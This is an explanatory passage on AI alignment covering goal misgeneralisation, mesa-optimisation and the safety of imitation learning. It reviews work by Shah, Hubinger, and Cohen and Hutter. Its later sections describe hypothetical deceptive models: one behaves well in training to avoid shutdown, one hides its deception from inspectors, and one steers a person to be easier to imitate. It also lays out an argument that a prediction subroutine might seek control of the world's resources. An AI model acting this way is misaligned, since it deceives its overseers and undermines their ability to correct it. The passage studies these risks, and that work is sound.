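Neither demonstration nor decomposition removes the problem by itself. Behavioural cloning gives the same loss to any two policies that agree in the recorded states, whatever they do elsewhere. Scoring individual steps can't distinguish two policies that take the same steps in training, and iterated amplification trains only on the questions the designer chose.

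But a designer can choose demonstrations to separate rival goals. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. The user, Alice, strongly prefers non-stop flights, and she also prefers cheap ones and dislikes flying at night. Her true preferences give each unit of cost a weight of −1, each stop −5 and a night flight −3. The assistant instead learns weights of +1, −5 and +2, which would mean that she likes expensive night flights. Both sets of weights explain her past choices, including the one in the first three rows:

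| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New option: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New option: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Alice's dislike of stops decided her earlier choices, so they revealed little about her preferences on price or time of day. When offered the two new flights, the assistant books the one she would like less. One recorded choice between two such flights would have ruled out the learned weights, just as one delivery to a grey shelf made the red-object reward much less likely.

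The successful tests in CoinRun and the other mazes added situations that separate the intended goal from others, and supplied a correct reward in them rather than demonstrations. Armstrong and colleagues came closer to testing the idea with human guidance. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate rewards that fit its earlier training. They proposed showing a person one image for each candidate so that the person could pick the one that showed the right goal.

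After the correct candidate was selected, the agent trained on it for 100,000 more steps and got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no one choosing between them, got it in 65.4%. A single answer therefore helped a lot once the method had found the right question. However, this was one game with two obvious candidates, and the researchers used their company's proprietary algorithm, which makes the result harder to check.

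A system could also ask a person whenever the goals that fit its training would lead to different actions, much like the cautious imitator that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose. Shah and colleagues warn that it might ask too often, because a large set of possible goals will nearly always include one that would lead to a different action.

Step scores can help if the intended route differs from the one a rival goal requires. Suppose the designer gives the delivery robot a point for scanning the label before it turns towards a shelf. A policy that never looks at labels now scores lower, even in rooms where the correct shelf is blue. But a policy that scans the label and then always goes to the blue shelf still gets full marks in those rooms, because a score for collecting information doesn't measure how the system would use it. There seems to be no direct test of whether step scores reduce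 goal misgeneralisation.

### Can an imitator have a goal of its own?

The agents in these experiments may have learned only simple habits, such as running right. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying possibility, that a trained model might itself search for actions that serve an objective it represents internally. They called this *mesa-optimisation*. The internal objective could differ from the one used in training. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require such a search, and that their experiments don't demonstrate one.

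Shah and colleagues explain why a learned objective could be hard to detect. They describe two very capable models. One does the task as intended. The other has a different goal, but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave perfectly during training, so scoring that behaviour cannot distinguish them.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, applies this worry to iterated amplification. He distinguishes *outer alignment*, whether people would like a model that pursued the training objective, from *inner alignment*, whether training produces such a model. Imitating a tree of careful people might be a good objective, but training on it could still produce a model that pursues a different one.

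As a safeguard, a person helped by the previous version could inspect each new version for deception. Hubinger points out that the new version might be more capable than the system it learned to imitate, because it has to compress what a group of consultations does. A deceptive model might also learn to hide its deception from the inspector.

He suggests that *myopia* may be easier to check than honesty. A myopic model chooses an answer because it is close to what the person it imitates would say, not because of the answer's effects. A model that isn't myopic might, for example, give simpler and less useful answers when that person consults it, so that the person becomes easier to predict and imitate.

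Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025) that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a person. Since advanced imitators are likely to imitate well, they conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from imitation learning should provide a rigorous argument.

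A critic can object that the recordings contain nobody who had the chance to take total control, so they don't show what a person would do with that chance. Cohen and Hutter's point about extinction is harder to dismiss, because all it assumes about people is that most of them want humanity to survive. But both points also assume that the imitator still resembles a person in situations unlike its training, and the argument about the two models concerns that assumption. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also covers only extinction, and an imitator could do serious harm without causing it.

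They reply to six arguments that imitators are dangerous, including one from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper. Another, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, also involves a goal inside the imitator:

1. To predict a person well, the imitator has to decide what to pay attention to.
2. A subroutine makes these decisions with the goal of accurate prediction.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over the world's resources.
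4. The subroutine will therefore try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter answer that such a subroutine would need to believe that its choices affect the outside world. Until the prediction is finished, its choices change only a computation inside the computer, and it has never seen them affect anything else. The simplest explanation of its experience is that they never will, since assuming outside effects would complicate its model of the world without explaining anything it has seen. It also has no reason to care what happens after the prediction, because its job is then done.

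This is a good reply to the argument as stated, but it depends on the subroutine's goal not extending beyond the current prediction. A model with a goal in the outside world could pursue it through its finished answers, which people read and act on. The reply therefore makes one route to a dangerous goal less plausible, but it doesn't rule out training producing such a goal in another way.

Cohen and Hutter's argument also covers only pure imitation. Training the imitator further on a reward, even with a KL penalty, can bring out behaviour that pure imitation would seldom produce.

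Letting an imitator ask for help allows a firmer guarantee. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator that learns while it acts and sometimes asks the demonstrator what to do. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator has an upper limit. The event can be anything the designer considers dangerous. The requests quickly become less frequent, but the demonstrator has to remain available, whereas a system that learns once from fixed recordings doesn't need this.
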